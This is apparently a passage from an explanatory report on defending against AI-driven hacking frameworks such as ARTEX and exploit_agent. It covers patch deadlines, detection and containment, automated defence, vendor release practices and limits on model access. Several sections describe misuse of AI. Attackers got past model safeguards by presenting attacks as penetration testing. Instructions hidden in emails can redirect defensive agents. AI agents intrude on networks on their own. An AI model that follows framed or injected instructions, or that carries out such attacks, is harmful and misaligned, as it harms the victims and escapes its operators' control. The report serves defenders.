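*美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site iThome, reports that, depending on the answers, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch, or can wait until the system's next upgrade. The three days include weekends, and an agency that can't patch in time may switch the system off or disconnect it from the internet. CyberScoop reports that for a flaw that meets all four criteria, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in, which addresses the zero-day problem as far as a rule about deadlines can.

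Patching within three days would have been just fast enough for PaperCut's customers, whose servers came under mass attack four days after the patch came out. It would be too slow against a tool that had an exploit ready on the first evening.

CISA's list of exploited flaws may be a weak point. In 陳's examples of three-day flaws, attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A framework that analyses each patch as it appears could be the first to exploit a flaw, before CISA has any reason to list it. If the shortest deadline depends on the listing, it starts only after someone has been attacked.

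Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so it is too early to say whether they can keep to three days. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, chose the same date for its matching rules. The directive doesn't bind private companies or the French websites that interested the operator of exploit_agent.

### Detecting and containing a break-in

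Patching would not stop every attack, even if everyone patched immediately. According to the Verizon study, about 31 percent of breaches begin with an exploited flaw. That is more than begin with stolen credentials, but over two thirds begin some other way. The operator of exploit_agent also had password-guessing scripts.

Patches also cannot close some of the entry points used in attacks with ARTEX, the open-source testing framework. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* lists entry points such as weak administrator passwords and passwords left in a website's own code. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told Todd that "no vendor ships a patch" for a password in code an organisation wrote itself.

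#### Why the frameworks are noisy

GTIG found that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". A careful human intruder may try one thing and wait a day, while an agent quickly tries many routes and leaves a record of each failure. The FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), reports that agents sent more than 500 requests to guess folder names on a website and listed over 110,000 entries in the directory of accounts and machines in a victim's network.

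The FBI published a follow-up, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. An executive order tells the agency to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The signs the FBI lists include failed requests that are sent again within moments in altered form, and accounts created within seconds. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex" in the label a program uses to identify itself to a website.

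Attackers can easily change such a label, and the FBI warns that they may. The FBI also advises checking the internet addresses on its list before blocking them, because a cloud company may have since reassigned them to harmless customers. Searching for the ARTEX labels would not detect exploit_agent. GTIG expects defenders' advantage to shrink as the tools become stealthier.

Decoys may stay useful longer than labels because they depend on what an intruder wants. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 test runs of ARTEX in an Amazon cloud environment containing canaries, which are decoys such as fake passwords that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. ARTEX touched at least one canary in every run, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and set up the test itself, so the rate in a customer's network could be lower. Decoys inside a network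 also can't prevent the initial break-in, which is what exploit_agent automates.

#### Loud failures and quiet successes

The most visible part of an attack may not be the part that succeeds. In October, a Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Todd reports that Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successful ones. From 15 October, the group got in with stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise backup applications that customers had already approved.

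Microsoft logs sign-ins by applications separately from sign-ins by people. A security team that watched only the logs for people would therefore have seen the failed attack but missed the successful one. The FBI tells organisations to review both successful and failed application sign-ins.

The size of this breach is uncertain. The FBI alert says the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' environments, but the version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins", so the figure shouldn't be read as a count of confirmed break-ins.

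#### Little time to respond

An attack's noise helps defenders only if someone acts on it in time. According to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. An alert that arrives at two in the morning and waits for the day shift would be read too late to stop an intrusion that fast. Cisco Talos also warns that the frameworks can be too fast for people to identify, assess and stop an attack. It recommends containment and a response plan that the organisation has already tested.

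Containment means limiting how far an intruder gets after breaking in, and there is some evidence that it works. The FBI describes AI agents trying four methods of reaching the servers that control a network's accounts. Endpoint protection (security software on individual machines) blocked them. But the agents had also listed the Windows machines that lacked one company's security software, so protecting most machines isn't enough.

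Most of the basic measures that Google and the FBI recommend are old. An organisation should know which of its systems are reachable from the internet, put a named person in charge of each, and disconnect those it doesn't need. It should allow access to administration pages only from trusted networks, and divide its network so that an attacker who hacks one web server can't reach everything else. The FBI adds that passwords and keys used by programs should expire soon and each permit only one task.

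Disconnecting forgotten systems may be the most useful item on the list for the owner of a small website. Once an old test copy of the site is offline, exploit_agent can't attack it and nobody has to remember to patch it.

### Automating the defence

Google argues that people can't keep up with automated attacks, however well they organise themselves. deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, made this case in April in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. He expects AI to produce so many new flaws and exploits that staff who sort and fix them by hand will burn out and fall behind. He concludes that security staff should coordinate AI systems instead of investigating each alert themselves.

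Google sells or develops tools for several parts of this work:

- Big Sleep searches code for unknown flaws, and CodeMender writes fixes.
- A triage agent in Google's security software investigates alerts and gives a verdict with its reasons.
- Three agents from Wiz look for weaknesses as an attacker would, trace them to their source and investigate attacks.

The argument about workload is plausible, but deSouza doesn't compare organisations that use these tools with those that don't, and Google profits if readers accept the conclusion. He also concedes that emergency response "still depends on clear human processes". Much of his advice for organisations with weaker security, such as keeping an inventory and setting deadlines for repairs, needs no AI.

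#### Whether automatic patching works

There is good evidence from outside Google that AI can write patches. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA ran in 2025 with Google's support, seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. Better patch-writing helps vendors, but exploit_agent attacks flaws that already have a patch, on systems where operators haven't installed it.

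Automatic installation addresses that problem. WordPress has installed its own minor updates by default since 2013, so a small site can receive a security fix without its owner doing anything. It usually doesn't update add-ons automatically unless the owner turns that on, and VulnCheck linked much of the recent rise in exploited flaws to add-ons. That fits the idea that automatic updates protect websites, although add-ons also vary more in quality than WordPress itself. deSouza recommends automatic patching for internet-facing systems where possible.

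Automatic updates can also do damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The update changed detection settings rather than patching a flaw, but a bad patch sent to every customer at once could do the same. A vendor can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and waiting before updating the rest, but this leaves the remaining machines exposed for longer.

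An attacker may also tamper with the update. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update in which hackers had hidden a backdoor. Updating promptly usually protects customers, but here it put them at risk. deSouza acknowledges the conflict between updating immediately and keeping a version known to be safe.

For most small web applications, automatic updates still seem the better choice. A bad update might break the website for an hour until the owner restores a backup, but nobody can retrieve customer data stolen through an unpatched flaw. A hospital or a power station has more to lose from a bad update, so it has more reason to test each one first.

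#### Letting software contain an attack

The FBI recommends that systems revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decisions afterwards. Hogue-Spears makes a similar point to Todd, saying that organisations where a committee must approve disabling an application should find out whether the approval takes longer than the attack.

False alarms are the main drawback of automated response. Software that can disconnect a machine will sometimes disconnect the wrong one, and an attacker might set off alarms on purpose to shut a business down. It therefore makes sense to automate steps that staff can easily reverse, such as disabling an application. Deleting the application may be harder to undo, and the FBI advises against deletion as a first response because it can destroy evidence.

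Attackers can also use defensive AI as a way in. An agent that reads emails or customer requests may come across instructions an attacker has hidden in them. The FBI says such systems must be unable to make payments, alter records or change settings without a person's approval, though it wants emergency containment to proceed without one. These positions are consistent, since delay is dangerous in an emergency and mostly harmless for the other actions, but an organisation that buys one AI product for both jobs will have to configure it carefully.

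### Changing how vendors publish fixes

Vendors can shorten the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. Much of the code in Google's Chrome browser is open, so outsiders can see a fix before users receive it. Google reported in 2023 that this gap had averaged 35 days before the company began releasing security updates every two weeks, which cut the gap to about 15 days. It then moved to weekly updates. More frequent releases don't require vendors to make their code less open, but they help only where updates install automatically, as they do for most Chrome users. An operator who installs web application updates by hand may fall further behind.

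A vendor can also announce the time of a release in advance without describing the flaw. In October 2014, automated attacks on Drupal, another program for publishing websites, began within hours of a patch. Drupal's security team told owners to assume that attackers had compromised any site not updated within seven hours. Before patching a similarly serious flaw in March 2018, Drupal announced the day and hour of the release a week ahead so that owners could have someone ready. Advance notice also tells attackers when to be ready, but a framework that compares patches continuously doesn't need the warning, and the people who run the sites do.

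Developers can go further by giving selected companies the fix early. In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, spent two days working with hosting providers on temporary protections before disclosing a severe flaw. Such protections can cover many sites whose owners do nothing. But the developers have to decide whom to trust, small providers may be left out, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The protections also carry risks. Two days after the disclosure, Cloudflare caused an outage of about 25 minutes while changing its systems to guard against the React flaw.

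Some vendors withhold the description of a flaw until most users have updated. This doesn't stop patch comparison, and it deprives defenders of details they need to look for break-ins. Withholding the source code of the fix as well would slow attackers down, but open-source projects would then be asking users to install changes that nobody outside the project can check.

BOD 26-04 and Google's advice leave these choices to vendors and focus on operators. That leaves most of the work to those least able to do it, particularly small organisations with no security staff.

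### Restricting the models

A company that hosts a model can close an attacker's account or cancel a key. With exploit_agent, the companies behind the frontier models could have done this once Google told them which keys were in the configuration file. The operator could open new accounts or steal someone else's key, so a ban often only interrupts the attacker. Victims can help by watching their bills. Todd writes that the FBI asks them to report unusual AI charges and unexpected connections to AI services.

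Cutting off exploit_agent's access to frontier models would not necessarily have stopped it, because it could also call local models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. How much losing the frontier models would have slowed the framework depends on which model did the difficult work.

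ARTEX shows that withdrawing a framework can achieve little once others have copied it. Its developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, but others already had copies, and by early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages on the internet, according to the FBI. The framework works with models from many companies. Attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no visible safeguards when the user presented the task as penetration testing. If one AI company tightens its rules, attackers may therefore switch to another company's models.

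Restricting access to the best models can still give defenders time. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by about half a year. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model by then with the hacking abilities that companies keep behind an account today. Defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws with the better model, but half a year is short for organisations that take 43 days to install one patch.

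Developers of open-weight models can try to remove dangerous abilities before publication. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Much of that ability probably comes from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model useless to its customers. Someone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material.

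Safeguards on hosted models also hinder defenders. A request to explain what a patch fixed may come from an attacker or from an administrator deciding whether to install it immediately, and the wording is much the same in both cases. An AI company can give fuller access to security professionals who prove who they are, but the owner of a small website is unlikely to apply.
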